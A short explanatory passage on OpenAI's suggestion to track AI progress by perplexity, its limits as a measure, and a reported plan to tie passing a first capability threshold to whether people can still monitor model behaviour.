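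OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. The score can keep falling after a model has passed human tests, so it is useful for measuring superhuman AI. But it has no obvious human level, and a small fall could come with a large gain in some dangerous skill. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and that permission to pass the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

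Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.
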